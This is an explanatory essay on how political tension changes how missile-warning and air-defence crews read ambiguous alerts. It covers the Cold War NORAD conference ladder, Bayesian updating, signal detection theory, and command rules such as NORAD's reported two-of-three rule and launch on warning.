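# How political tension changes operators' reading of ambiguous warning signals

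## What warning crews do and where political tension enters

Armed forces keep crews on watch day and night for missile and air attack. The signals they receive are often ambiguous. A spot of heat on a satellite image, or an aircraft that does not answer the radio, can mean an attack, an equipment fault or something harmless, and the crew may have only minutes to judge which. Political tension, meaning a period when governments think war with a particular opponent is more likely than usual, can change that judgement. A crew that would dismiss a signal in a quiet year may report the same signal as an attack during a crisis. Some of that change is good reasoning and some is error, and an outside observer may be unable to tell them apart.

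### Two kinds of crew

Missile early-warning crews watch from command centres for ballistic missiles launched thousands of kilometres away. In the United States, they rely on infrared satellites and radars. The satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust while its engines burn, registering a launch within minutes of liftoff, as Cortino and Murphy explain in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (2026). Radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom then track the object in flight. In January 2026, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, described a Pentagon plan to add missile-warning satellites in low orbit, but the combination of infrared sensors and radar dates back to the 1970s.

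Infrared sensors and radars tend to fail for different reasons. Sunlight on high cloud can resemble a rocket plume in the infrared, but it doesn't produce a radar track of a missile. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System*, a Senate investigation of two false warnings that June, called checking one type of sensor against the other a "fundamental and critical design feature". They also noted that there was little time for this check, because a Soviet land-based missile would take about 30 minutes to arrive and a submarine-launched missile could arrive sooner. Submarine-launched missiles could also destroy many of the radars and command posts on which the rest of the warning depended. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a satellite alert false in 1983, worked in the Soviet counterpart of this system.

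An air-defence crew works aboard a warship or at a missile battery on land. For each object that the radar detects, the combat system opens a track, which is a record with a number, position, speed and altitude. The crew has to decide whether the object is an attacker, a friendly aircraft or an airliner. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment helps by sending a radio query, which an aircraft with a working transponder answers with a code. An aircraft flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers 80 kilometres in a little over five minutes, so the crew may have to decide in less time than that.

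The crews also differ in whether they can act on their own conclusions. A missile-warning crew reports its conclusions to somebody else. Hart and Goldwater recommended keeping the people who judge whether the country is under attack separate from the people who respond. On a warship, the captain both weighs the evidence about a track and gives the order to fire, and the ship is probably the target if the track is hostile. The crew of the US cruiser Vincennes were in that position in 1988, when they shot down an Iranian airliner.

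An alert is a report from a sensor or computer that an attack may be under way. Either crew can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm is an alert when there is no attack, and a miss is a real attack that nobody recognises as one. Designers can reduce one error by accepting more of the other, but they can't eliminate both. US warning satellites of the Cold War compared each heat source with the recorded signatures of earlier Soviet missiles, but Hart and Goldwater noted that other things in the atmosphere and on the ground give similar readings. Accepting looser matches swamps the crew with irrelevant reports, while requiring closer ones means the system may miss a launch.

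How much a warning crew should favour speed over certainty depends on its job. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a declassified 2011 rulebook from US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces. The rulebook requires warnings of an attack on the country as a whole to be both fast and "unambiguous". For short-range missiles aimed at troops in a region, where flight times are brief, it puts speed first and explicitly allows more false reports. Soldiers who take shelter because of a false report lose a few minutes, but an air-defence crew, which is just as short of time, may launch a missile because of one.

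### One alert on the Cold War ladder

During the Cold War, the United States handled alerts through a series of telephone conferences, each involving more senior people than the last. If a satellite registered a heat source in the Soviet Union in 1980, the data went to NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for attack on North America, and the duty officers at four command posts joined a Missile Display Conference. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985), the Pentagon's command centre opened the conference while NORAD's command director contacted sensor sites around the world, then told the others whether the launch threatened North America. The conference ended when NORAD's commander judged whether the data showed a threat.

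Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine Missile Display Conferences in the eighteen months from January 1979 through June 1980. Officers held another 147 in that period to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America.

If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, the next step was a Threat Assessment Conference. It brought in people senior to the duty officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer. They asked what kind of threat it was and what to do at once to keep forces from being destroyed on the ground, for instance preparing an airborne command post for takeoff. Hart and Goldwater listed four such conferences held in 1979 and 1980.

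Sources disagree about what it took to convene a Threat Assessment Conference. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, describe it as the result of confirmation by a second sensor system, but the cases suggest a looser standard. On 3 October 1979, one radar on the US West Coast reported, with high confidence, a submarine-launched missile heading for the sea off Oregon, and that report was enough to convene the conference. William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, was on the call. According to Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, officers considered a further call that would have brought in the secretary of defense, but held back when no second radar confirmed the launch. The object was an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile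 Warning*, described a conference in March 1980 about a real Soviet missile launch from the Kuril Islands. The launch itself was not unusual, but the computed area of possible impact included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. It was a training exercise, and the conference closed within five minutes. A second sensor therefore seems to have mattered more for escalating beyond the conference than for convening it.

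The highest-level conference, the Missile Attack Conference, brought in the president to discuss whether and how to respond to an attack that NORAD believed to be real. According to a White House notification chart from February 1977, published by the National Security Archive, a Threat Assessment Conference immediately became a Missile Attack Conference if NORAD rated its assessment medium or high. NORAD alone made this rating, within minutes. The most senior person on the line then asked the president to join.

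No real alert had reached this step by October 1980, when Hart and Goldwater reported. President Jimmy Carter took part in a simulated one in October 1977, the first such exercise to include a president. David Aaron, then deputy national security adviser, told the National Security Archive (2024) that more than twenty people were on the line and that Carter had no idea who most of them were. The names of at least some steps have since changed. The 2011 rulebook that Hayes analysed refers to National Event and National Threat conferences.

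### Tactical and strategic warning

Almost everything that moved an alert up this ladder was tactical warning, which is sensor evidence that an attack has begun. Strategic warning is intelligence and political evidence that an attack is likely soon, such as troop movements, intercepted messages or a broken-off negotiation. Usage varies a good deal, however. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, apply "strategic warning" to detection by satellites and radars. The 2011 rulebook defines it as notice, probably from intelligence sources, that hostilities "may be imminent", and allows that notice to come minutes, days or even longer ahead. Hayes points out that this conflates two different things.

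Political tension reaches a crew as strategic warning, through an intelligence briefing, an order raising the readiness level (how prepared for war the forces have been told to be) or the news. A heat source on the crew's screen is tactical warning. The report needs to explain how strategic warning changes the way the crew interprets what it sees on the screen.

The economist Thomas Schelling described the effect early and briefly in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960). He imagined an incident after which the United States and the Soviet Union had both gone to extraordinary readiness and neither dared stand down first. He wrote that in that posture, misunderstandings, false alarms and accidents "are more likely to occur, and are more likely to be interpreted as significant."

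That sentence contains two claims, one about the number of false alarms and the other about how people interpret each one. Schelling did not explain why the number should rise, but possible reasons include more aircraft in the air, more equipment running, and tired people on longer watches. He thought the danger lay in how people interpret the alarms, because he believed that wars start through decisions rather than accidents. He gave no data for either claim. He reasoned from how frightened opponents would behave, in an essay whose main case was for nuclear forces secure enough to wait. He also did not say what makes an alarm seem significant, though at least four different things in operators' thinking or rules could.

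### Four places where tension can act

Tension can change the prior, the probability a person gives to an attack before considering the alert. In ordinary times this is very low because, on the ladder's record, crews evaluated 147 possible threats in eighteen months and none was an attack. A crisis can raise it for good reason, because states attack more often in crises than outside them. Low tension can have the opposite effect. In November 1979 a training tape put a massive simulated Soviet attack onto NORAD's displays, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* credits the low tension of the time with making staff sceptical from the beginning.

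Political tension can also change the rules of evidence, meaning what an organisation requires before it treats an attack as established. Commanders usually write these rules long before a crew applies them. In their model of accidental nuclear war, Barrett and colleagues assume that in calm periods the United States and Russia want both satellites and radars to report an attack before leaders consider launching, and that in a crisis one of the two is enough. They admit that outsiders cannot be sure of this. If they are right, an operator could believe and do the same things in both situations, and the alert would still go further in a crisis.

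A third possibility is a lower decision threshold, the probability of attack at which a person reports, escalates or fires. The threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do, so it differs from one action to the next. Until June 1980 the duty officer at Strategic Air Command, which ran the US bombers, had instructions to send crews to their aircraft on any indication of missile attack. Hart and Goldwater thought that prudent, because the step was modest and the bombers had very few minutes to escape. Launching a missile should require much stronger evidence. Tension lowers thresholds when it makes waiting look more dangerous. In *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a 2016 study for the RAND Corporation, Barrett writes that leaders in a crisis may be "psychologically or strategically predisposed" to launch on apparently credible indications. The distinction matters because commanders have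 a reason to act on weaker evidence if their forces really are more exposed, but not if they are merely frightened.

Finally, tension can distort perception through expectation bias, the tendency to perceive or weigh evidence so that it agrees with what one expects. An operator who expects an attack may report that a climbing aircraft is descending, or may notice the one return that fits an attack and overlook three that do not. An operator who expects peace may make the opposite error and miss a real attack.

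These four effects of tension can be hard to distinguish from outside the room, since each ends with a crew in a crisis treating a doubtful signal as an attack. One way to separate them is to imagine a second officer looking at the same display. If tension has changed only the prior, the two officers will agree that the aircraft is at 12,000 feet and climbing, but may disagree about what it is. Each can explain why, and an officer with better intelligence about the crisis may well be right. The officers will also agree on the altitude if tension has changed only the rules or thresholds. Commanders can debate in advance whether those changes are wise, which depends on how good the sensors are and how much harm each kind of error would do.

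A distorted reading cannot be defended in the same way. Someone who already thinks an attack is likely can reasonably conclude on weaker evidence that one has begun, but only if that expectation has not changed how they read the display. If it has, the crew counts the same political fear twice, once as background and again as if it were radar evidence. The reading is then wrong even if the crew reaches the correct conclusion by luck.

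## How the expected chance of attack changes what an alert means

Bayes' rule, a theorem for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how much a rise in tension should change a crew's belief that an alert signals a real attack. A crew whose belief changes by more than that has made an error.

The rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

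posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of attack before the alert, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the alert is if there is an attack than if there is none.

The CIA tried Bayes' theorem on the problem of predicting war. The analyst Jack Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, gave the example of foreign troops moving to a border. If that is twice as likely when war is imminent as when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 2 and the odds of war double, whatever they were before. Analysts in the trial judged only the ratio for each new item, and a computer updated the odds. They judged the ratio by comparing how likely the report would be if war was coming with how likely it would be if war wasn't coming. Their own opinion about whether war was coming was not supposed to affect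 this comparison.

### One alert in calm and in crisis

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose the chance of an attack beginning in any ten-minute window is 1 in 10 million in calm periods and 1 in 10,000 in a crisis. The calm figure is equivalent to an average of one attack about every 190 years. The crisis figure gives roughly a one in six chance of attack over thirteen days, the usual length given for the Cuban missile crisis.

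The sensor detects 95% of attacks. When there is no attack, it gives a false alarm in 1 window out of 10,000, or about five times a year. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.95 divided by 0.0001, which is 9,500.

In calm periods, the posterior odds are 1/10,000,000 × 9,500, or 0.00095, so the probability of attack after the alert is about 0.1%. In a crisis, the odds are 1/10,000 × 9,500, or 0.95, so the probability is 49%.

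Counting cases gives the same result. Ten million calm windows contain one attack, which the sensor will probably catch, and about a thousand false alarms, so only about one alert in a thousand is real. Ten thousand crisis windows contain one attack and one false alarm, so an alert is about equally likely to be either. Attacks are more common in a crisis, but the sensor works the same way and false alarms are no more frequent.

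The officer needs to know how likely an attack is when there is an alert. The sensor's record of staying quiet in 9,999 of 10,000 peaceful windows doesn't measure that, but it makes the sensor sound almost infallible, so people often find the result for calm periods hard to accept.

The example also assumes that the likelihood ratio stays the same in a crisis, which may overstate the sensor's reliability. Schelling expected false alarms to become more frequent when both sides were at extraordinary readiness. If they became ten times as frequent, the ratio would fall to 950, and a crisis alert would mean about a 9% chance of attack instead of 49%. Zlotnick noticed a similar problem in political intelligence. A large country that means only to frighten its neighbour will also move troops to the border, so once the threats have begun, the troop movement is nearly as likely without an invasion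 as with one. Its likelihood ratio drops to about 1, and it hardly changes the odds of invasion. Tension can therefore raise the prior and weaken the evidence at the same time, and a crew that adjusts only for the higher prior will believe too many alerts.

### What a second sensor adds

Suppose a second sensor also reports an attack, and this report is 100 times more likely if the attack is real than if it is not. If the two sensors are independent, the crew can multiply the current odds by 100. The calm odds rise from 0.00095 to 0.095, a probability of about 9%, and the crisis odds rise from 0.95 to 95, a probability of about 99%.

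Two sensors are independent in the sense used here if, when there is no attack, a false alarm on one does not make a false alarm on the other more likely. Statisticians call this conditional independence, and infrared satellites and radars come close to it. The reports of two good sensors will still tend to agree, because both will report a real attack.

A second sensor adds almost nothing if it shares the first one's fault. Suppose both sensors send their data through the same computer, and a fault there that causes a false alarm on the first also causes one on the second 90% of the time. The second sensor still catches 95% of attacks. Its likelihood ratio, given that the first sensor has already reported, is 0.95 divided by 0.90, or about 1.06. Its report therefore raises the probability of attack in the crisis from 49% to only 50%. The training tape of November 1979 caused a fault of this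 kind. It could put a false attack on any number of displays, so an officer would have learned very little by comparing them.

Even a small overlap in the causes of false alarms makes the second alert much weaker evidence. If only one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms comes from a cause that also sets off the second, the second sensor's ratio falls from 100 to about 9. In a crisis, two alerts would then mean an 89% chance of attack instead of 99%, which raises the chance of a false alarm about tenfold.

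In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016) model mathematically when an intelligence analyst should issue a warning. They treat dependent sources as a single source, which is sound but hard to do if nobody knows which sources depend on each other. They concede that when a report's origin is unknown, the analyst may have to assume that it comes from a new source, and that this assumption may be "dubious".

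A second sensor's silence is also evidence. Suppose that in the illustrative case the independent sensor should have detected any attack by now. It misses only 5% of real attacks, so its silence is about twenty times more likely if there is no attack, and the probability of attack in the crisis falls from 49% to just under 5%. Blum and Paté-Cornell apply the same reasoning to the days before Pearl Harbor. American listeners last picked up radio signals attributed to the Japanese carriers on 26 November 1941, and some analysts reported the silence that followed as no indication of movement. Yet a US study earlier that year had warned that a raiding force might reach Hawaii without warning from intelligence, while heavy radio traffic was normal around Japan's Pacific island bases. The silence was therefore more likely for some positions of the fleet than for others.

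| Evidence (illustrative figures) | Chance of attack in calm | Chance of attack in crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Before any alert | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| One sensor reports | 0.1% | 49% |
| An independent second sensor also reports | 9% | 99% |
| A second sensor with the same fault also reports | 0.1% | 50% |
| An independent second sensor stays silent | 0.005% | 5% |

The chance of accidental war also depends on how many sensors leaders wait for. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a US Navy lieutenant's thesis, compares two policies. With launch on warning, leaders consider launching after a report from either satellites or radars. With launch under attack, they wait for reports from both. Marsh found accidental war "not very probable" if leaders wait for both, and significantly more likely if they don't.

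### From belief to action

A probability of 49% doesn't settle what a crew should do. That depends on the harm each mistake would cause. Let C_FA be the harm from acting when there is no attack, and C_M the extra harm from failing to act when there is one. If the probability of attack is p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FA and waiting has an expected cost of p × C_M. Acting is better when the second is larger, which happens when

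p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_M)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If acting needlessly does 19 times as much harm as failing to act when needed, it is 95%. If failing to act is 10,000 times worse, the threshold is about 0.01%, and even a single alert during a calm period is enough to justify acting. The Strategic Air Command duty officer who sent bomber crews to their aircraft on any indication of attack could therefore have been right to do so even if he was quite sure that no attack was happening.

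Launching missiles is at the other end of the scale, because a mistaken launch would start a nuclear war. The harm from waiting is harder to define, since launching does not stop the missiles already in flight. It is mainly the loss of weapons on the ground and perhaps of the ability to retaliate. If enough weapons would survive an attack, waiting does much less harm and the threshold for launching moves close to 100%.

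In *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria*, Standley, Nuño and Sharpe tried to quantify this choice by measuring both kinds of harm in combat deaths. They concluded that no achievable false-alarm rate could justify launching on warning if the retaliation could be of any size. They thought launching could be rational if sensors established the attack's maximum size, for instance by confirming that only ten missiles were coming. Sending bombers into the air is safer because commanders can recall them, but Standley and colleagues point out that it might lead the other side to make its own launch decision.

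Crews usually have a third choice, which is to look for more evidence. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), a paper on medical treatment, derives two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat at once above the higher one, and order a test between them. For warning crews, the telephone conferences described in the previous section served as the test. Unlike most doctors, a warning crew has only minutes to test, and must then use whatever evidence it has to choose between acting and waiting.

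### Sensitivity and the criterion

The calculations so far treat an alert as something that either happens or doesn't, but the evidence behind it usually varies by degree, such as how bright a heat source is or how closely it matches the signature of a known missile. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed in the 1950s for electronic signals and psychologists later took up, describes how an observer turns such evidence into a yes-or-no judgment.

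The strength of the evidence can be plotted on a line from weak to strong. Values from harmless events form a bell curve towards the weak end, and values from attacks form one towards the strong end. The curves overlap, so a value in the middle could come from either. The observer picks a point on the line, called the criterion, and reports an attack whenever the evidence is stronger than this. Moving the criterion towards the weak end catches more attacks but also produces more false alarms.

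Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. It depends on the sensor, the display and the observer's eyesight and attention, and moving the criterion doesn't change it. While sensitivity stays fixed, reducing false alarms increases misses, and reducing misses increases false alarms, but a better sensor can reduce both.

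*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) gives the example of a radiologist reading mammograms who calls for further examination whenever the chance of cancer exceeds 5%. At that threshold, the radiologist finds 80 of every 100 cancers and raises a false alarm for 20 of every 100 healthy women. Lowering the threshold to 2% finds 95 of every 100 cancers but raises a false alarm for 50 of every 100 healthy women, even though the radiologist's skill at reading the images hasn't changed. The paper lists judging whether a plane intends to attack a ship as a similar problem.

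Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, give the formula for the best criterion. With the costs written as above, it is

c = [ln(prior odds against attack) + ln(C_FA / C_M)] / d′

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and c is the criterion's distance from the midpoint between the two curves, in standard deviations. A larger c means the observer should demand stronger evidence. The formula is equivalent to combining Bayes' rule with the decision threshold, so an observer who follows it reports an attack exactly when the posterior probability exceeds the threshold.

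According to the formula, if a crisis cuts the odds against attack a thousandfold, an observer should lower the criterion by ln(1,000)/d′, or 6.9/d′. The illustrative sensor, with its 95% detection rate and one false alarm in 10,000 windows, has a d′ of about 5.4, so its criterion should drop by 1.3 standard deviations. If a missed attack and a false alarm are equally bad, the best criterion in calm would catch only 37% of attacks and produce a false alarm about once in 3,000 years. In a crisis, the best criterion would catch 83% and produce one false alarm for every three and a half years of continuous crisis. A real sensor is unlikely to follow the extreme tails of the bell curves exactly, so the times between false alarms would probably differ, but the criterion should still drop in a crisis.

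With a poorer sensor (d′ = 2), the same rise in tension should move the criterion by about 3.5 standard deviations. So expectations should matter most when the display is least informative. This is worrying because an ambiguous display is also where a frightened operator can most easily see an attack that isn't there.

Crews may therefore raise more false alarms during a crisis either because they have become worse at reading their screens or because they have lowered their criterion for reporting an attack, as they should when an attack is more likely. To tell which, an investigator needs the rate of correct detections as well as the rate of false alarms. Experimenters can measure both in a laboratory, but nobody can for nuclear attack, because there have been no real attacks for crews to detect or miss.

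### How a justified shift goes wrong

A crew that believed a false alarm during a crisis is better judged by whether its belief changed by the right amount than by the fact alone that it would have dismissed the same alert a month earlier. If the crisis really had made attack a thousand times more likely, a crew that stuck to 0.1% would have been badly wrong, and over many such crises it would have ignored about as many attacks as false alarms.

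An inflated prior can make the crew read too much into an alert. Suppose the true chance of attack in this crisis is 1 in a million per window, ten times the calm figure, but the crew believes it is 1 in 10,000. The crew will then take an alert to mean a 49% chance of attack when the chance is about 1%. The crew reasons correctly from its prior, but an error in the prior odds changes the posterior odds by the same factor. Several briefings based on one intercepted message can inflate a prior in this way, because each sounds like a new reason to expect an attack. Like sensors with a shared fault, these briefings are not independent evidence.

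A crew that starts with the right prior can still go wrong by counting the tension twice. In the example, the crisis has already raised the odds of attack a thousandfold, which is why the alert brings them to 0.95. Suppose an officer then treats the crisis as further confirmation of the alert. Multiplying the odds by a thousand again gives 950, a probability of 99.9%. An alert that was about as likely to be false as true now seems almost certainly true, though no sensor has reported anything new. With a decision threshold of 95%, the officer would wrongly act. Swets and colleagues warn that including the same information twice artificially doubles its impact. The effect on the odds is larger than "doubles" suggests, because applying a factor of a thousand twice multiplies them by a million.

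Counting an expectation of attack twice is an easier mistake to make when the second count is hidden in a judgement about the sensor than when the calculation is written out. Zlotnick observed that an analyst's opinion of whether a report is accurate depends on what the analyst already believes. In 1962, for example, Cuban refugees said they had seen missiles near Havana. An analyst who thought the Soviet Union would never do anything so foolish would doubt the refugees, so their reports would do little to change the analyst's mind. A warning officer can make the reverse mistake. Expecting an attack, the officer decides that the satellite is probably working properly, gives the alert a higher likelihood ratio for that reason, and multiplies it by a prior that already includes the expectation. NORAD's practice of counting strategic warning alongside its satellites and radars could make the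 same mistake part of a formal rule if the people applying it had already raised their prior.

One check is to ask the officer how often the screen would look like this if there were no attack. News that the other side is holding a missile exercise should change the answer, because exercises make harmless launches more common, but news of a broken-off negotiation should not. An intercepted attack order that arrives after the alert is new evidence with its own likelihood ratio, and the officer is right to multiply the odds of attack by that ratio once.

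### Where the prior comes from

All of this depends on the expected chance of attack, which nobody has measured. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, an engineer at Stanford University, has worked on the problem since the 1980s. In *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985) calculated the probability of an accidental nuclear strike and the probability of being unable to respond to a real attack under each of four US launch policies, ranging from launching on warning to waiting for the first warheads to land. They then compared how much of one risk each policy traded for the other.

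Her *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* examines how to revise beliefs after a signal. It treats probability as a degree of belief, so even an event that has never happened can be given a probability. It also acknowledges that such probabilities may rest on so little evidence that they are "fuzzy", and examines how a decision maker should handle doubt about them when the possible result is an accidental nuclear war.

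Suppose an officer thinks the crisis prior is equally likely to be 1 in a million or 1 in 10,000. An alert would imply about a 1% chance of attack under the lower prior and 49% under the higher one. The correct method is to average the two priors and then apply Bayes' rule, which gives 32%. The higher prior dominates the average, so an officer who cannot rule out a very dangerous crisis should take the alert fairly seriously.

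One objection to such a calculation is that its inputs are made up. Warning crews have plenty of data on false alarms, but no comparable data on attacks and almost none on how leaders behave when a false alarm reaches them. The *Appendix and Supplement* to Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's (2013) model of accidental nuclear war lists between 43 and 255 Missile Display Conferences a year from 1977 to 1983. But to estimate the chance that leaders would launch after a serious false alarm in a calm period, Barrett and his colleagues had only one case, a Norwegian research rocket that Russia detected in 1995. They had no cases from a crisis, so they treated every probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely.

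Researchers who estimate the chance of war disagree, partly because they are measuring different things. Standley and colleagues started from wars between states since 1816. They multiplied the 31% chance that exactly one war begins in a given year by the 62% share of participating states that were defenders and the 46% share of wars that involved countries now in NATO. This gives a chance of about 8.8% a year that somebody attacks NATO. In *What Are the Odds* (2013), Carl Lundgren argues that classical statistics cannot handle so little data and uses Bayesian methods instead. He put the chance of nuclear war over the previous sixty-six years at more than 50%, or roughly 1% a year if spread evenly.

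With the illustrative sensor, a single alert would imply a 1.6% chance of attack using the first figure and 0.2% using the second. Neither figure is really the prior that a missile-warning crew needs, because most wars in the first calculation began without missiles, and the second includes wars that start by accident or grow out of conventional fighting. Both are also long-run averages, so they don't show how much the risk rises in a particular crisis, and the difference between 0.1% and 49% depends on that rise.

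Supporters of Bayesian methods reply that an officer who dismisses an alert in calm and believes it in a crisis is using two different priors, whether or not anyone has written them down. Zlotnick made this point about intelligence analysts, whose disagreements were just as serious when they expressed them in words rather than numbers. The reply is right, and it justifies stating a prior openly, but it doesn't justify trusting that prior to the nearest percentage point. A full calculation needs a lot of judgement. Blum and Paté-Cornell's model of Pearl Harbor, for example, required about 776 estimates of where the Japanese fleet might move next, and they filled in most of them using a simple rule that the fleet tends to head towards its target.

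A crew can get some use out of Bayes' rule without settling on a prior, by working backwards from the action. If an action requires a 95% probability of attack, the posterior odds must reach 19 to 1. The illustrative sensor multiplies the odds by 9,500, so the prior odds must be at least 1 in 500 per ten-minute window, which is equivalent to expecting an attack within about three and a half days. The officer then only has to judge whether an attack is at least that likely. With an independent second sensor, the required prior odds fall to 1 in 50,000, or roughly one attack a year.

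The method is least helpful when only one sensor reports during a crisis and the probability of attack needed to justify action is near the middle of the range. If the prior probability of attack assumed for the crisis in the example is ten times too high, the probability after the alert is actually 9%, and if it is ten times too low, the probability is 90%. The record of false alarms cannot show which is closer to the truth.

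## How command rules let political tension count as evidence

An officer who receives an alert during a crisis has to decide how much weight to give the crisis itself. NORAD's rules partly settled this in advance. In *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993), Bruce Blair described a formula under which intelligence about the likelihood of war counted as evidence of an attack, on the same footing as satellite or radar data. Under such a formula, tension can send a false alarm up the chain of command even if everyone in the room is calm and reads the screens correctly.

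### NORAD's two-of-three rule

Blair was a Minuteman missile launch officer in the early 1970s and later worked at the Brookings Institution. His book draws on discussions with American and Russian experts, including Russian launch officers. Barrett and colleagues quote its central passage in the appendix to their model of accidental nuclear war. NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and positive indications from any two justified a high-confidence assessment, the rating that brought the president into the conference.

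The command rules required two indications of an attack. In calm periods, intelligence gave no sign of one, so satellites and radars both had to report it. In a severe crisis, intelligence already counted as one indication, so a report from a single sensor was enough. Blair warned that a false alarm from one sensor might then convince NORAD that a Soviet attack was under way.

Nobody has published the rule. Marsh, whose 1985 thesis describes NORAD's peacetime procedures, confirms that intelligence fed into the commander's rating but gives it a smaller role than Blair does. NORAD's intelligence centre would report, for instance, that the Soviet Union had scheduled a test launch, which made an attack less likely. In Marsh's account, high confidence required both types of sensor. The claim that intelligence counted equally and could replace a missing sensor therefore rests on Blair's interviews.

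If Blair was right, the rule had some justification. In the illustrative example used earlier, two independent sensors reporting in calm gave a 9% chance of attack, while one sensor reporting in a crisis gave 49%, because the crisis multiplied the odds of attack by a thousand and a second sensor multiplied them by only a hundred. But 49% is not high confidence, and crises vary enormously. If a crisis raises the odds only tenfold, the same single alert means about a 1% chance of attack, yet the formula gave intelligence the same weight in both cases.

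Strategic warning, meaning intelligence that war is likely, may also stand for weeks, whereas a satellite report concerns the next half hour. During those weeks, any false alarm from a single sensor can supply the second of the two required warnings. The illustrative sensor raises a false alarm in one of every 10,000 ten-minute windows. A thirty-day crisis has 4,320 such windows, so the chance of at least one false alarm is about 35%.

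### A lost sensor as a sign of attack

NORAD also worried that an unexplained sensor failure during a crisis might be caused by sabotage or enemy jamming. According to Blair, it therefore treated such a failure as a positive indication of attack. Under the two-of-three rule, NORAD could in principle have reached high confidence without any sensor detecting a missile, because intelligence could have supplied one indication and a dead satellite link the other.

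A sensor outage is some evidence of an attack, because an attacker has good reason to blind the defender first, but it is usually much weaker evidence than a detection. Suppose an attacker would knock out a given sensor half the time, and that unexplained outages otherwise occur in one ten-minute window in a thousand, or about once a week. The likelihood ratio is then 0.5/0.001 = 500. With the crisis prior of 1 in 10,000, an outage implies about a 5% chance of attack. That is too high to ignore, but it is only a tenth of the 49% chance that follows a report of missiles.

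Tension also affects the judgment of whether an outage was hostile. The rule applied to sensors lost to "presumed hostile action", and an officer who expects war will presume it more readily. Even a correct presumption may not mean a nuclear attack. *Escalation through Entanglement*, an article on the vulnerability of command systems, points out that non-nuclear weapons can increasingly threaten the satellites and communications on which nuclear forces depend. In a conventional war, an officer could correctly conclude that the enemy had destroyed a warning satellite but wrongly expect a nuclear attack to follow.

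### Soviet and Russian rules

There is less evidence about the Soviet and Russian side. Barrett and colleagues take most of their account from a book edited by Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces. In a crisis, Soviet or Russian leaders could order a higher readiness level, and the system that manages the forces would probably switch from regular duty to "combat mode" at the same time. During regular duty, a satellite signal plays an important part in activating Kazbek, the communications network through which leaders give launch orders. That signal may matter less in combat mode, so the satellites may no longer serve as one of two independent checks.

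Radars alone could also produce a "missile attack" signal, but the criteria for identifying targets could then be stricter, and the tracking time longer, than for launches that the satellites had detected. A command that gives up the second sensor can recover some of the lost protection by setting stricter requirements for the remaining one, and Podvig's account suggests that Soviet and Russian designers did so. Blair mentions no such compensation in his description of NORAD's formula.

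According to Podvig's book, Russian doctrine allowed leaders to consider a first strike if an enemy attacked key parts of the warning or command system. Barrett and colleagues call this somewhat analogous to NORAD's treatment of outages in a crisis, but the Russian rule concerns when to strike, not what counts as evidence of a missile attack. It also requires an attack on the system, whereas NORAD's practice extended to unexplained failures.

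These comparisons are tentative. In its introduction to a collection of declassified American documents, the National Security Archive (2019) calls Soviet nuclear strategy "largely undocumented". Blair argued that launch on warning became central to Soviet planning as the sensors improved, but the Archive found no definitive information on its role in that planning.

### From launch under attack to launch on warning

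Analysts usually describe the change in a crisis as a move from launch under attack to launch on warning. Both postures let leaders launch missiles before the enemy's warheads land, but launch under attack requires warning from both satellites and radars, while launch on warning requires it from only one of them. Even for launch on warning, Marsh assumed that the detecting site would have to confirm the detection.

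Official usage was much looser. The National Security Archive notes that the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined "launch on warning" and "launch under attack" identically, as a launch after an attack is detected and before the first warhead arrives. Marsh wrote in 1985 that the United States had a policy of launch under attack and none of launch on warning, yet Blair recalled practising launch on warning a hundred times as a young officer between 1972 and 1974. President Reagan deliberately added to the confusion in his nuclear directive of the early 1980s, which said that the United States did not rely irrevocably on launch on warning, but that Soviet planners should remain very uncertain about what it would do.

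The purpose of giving up the second sensor is to save time. Marsh estimated that radars would confirm a satellite's report three to seven minutes after the system first evaluated it. For an apparent attack by land-based missiles on the United States, Barrett and colleagues put the most likely time left for a decision at 15.25 minutes if leaders wait for both kinds of sensors and 20.25 minutes if they don't. For missiles from a submarine near the coast, the figures are practically zero and 3.25 minutes, so a president who waited for confirmation would probably have no time left to act on it.

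Russia gains less from the change. Its leaders would have about 16 minutes instead of 11 against land-based missiles, but practically none against nearby submarines under either posture. Against those submarines, giving up the second sensor makes a false alarm more dangerous without giving leaders any more time to think.

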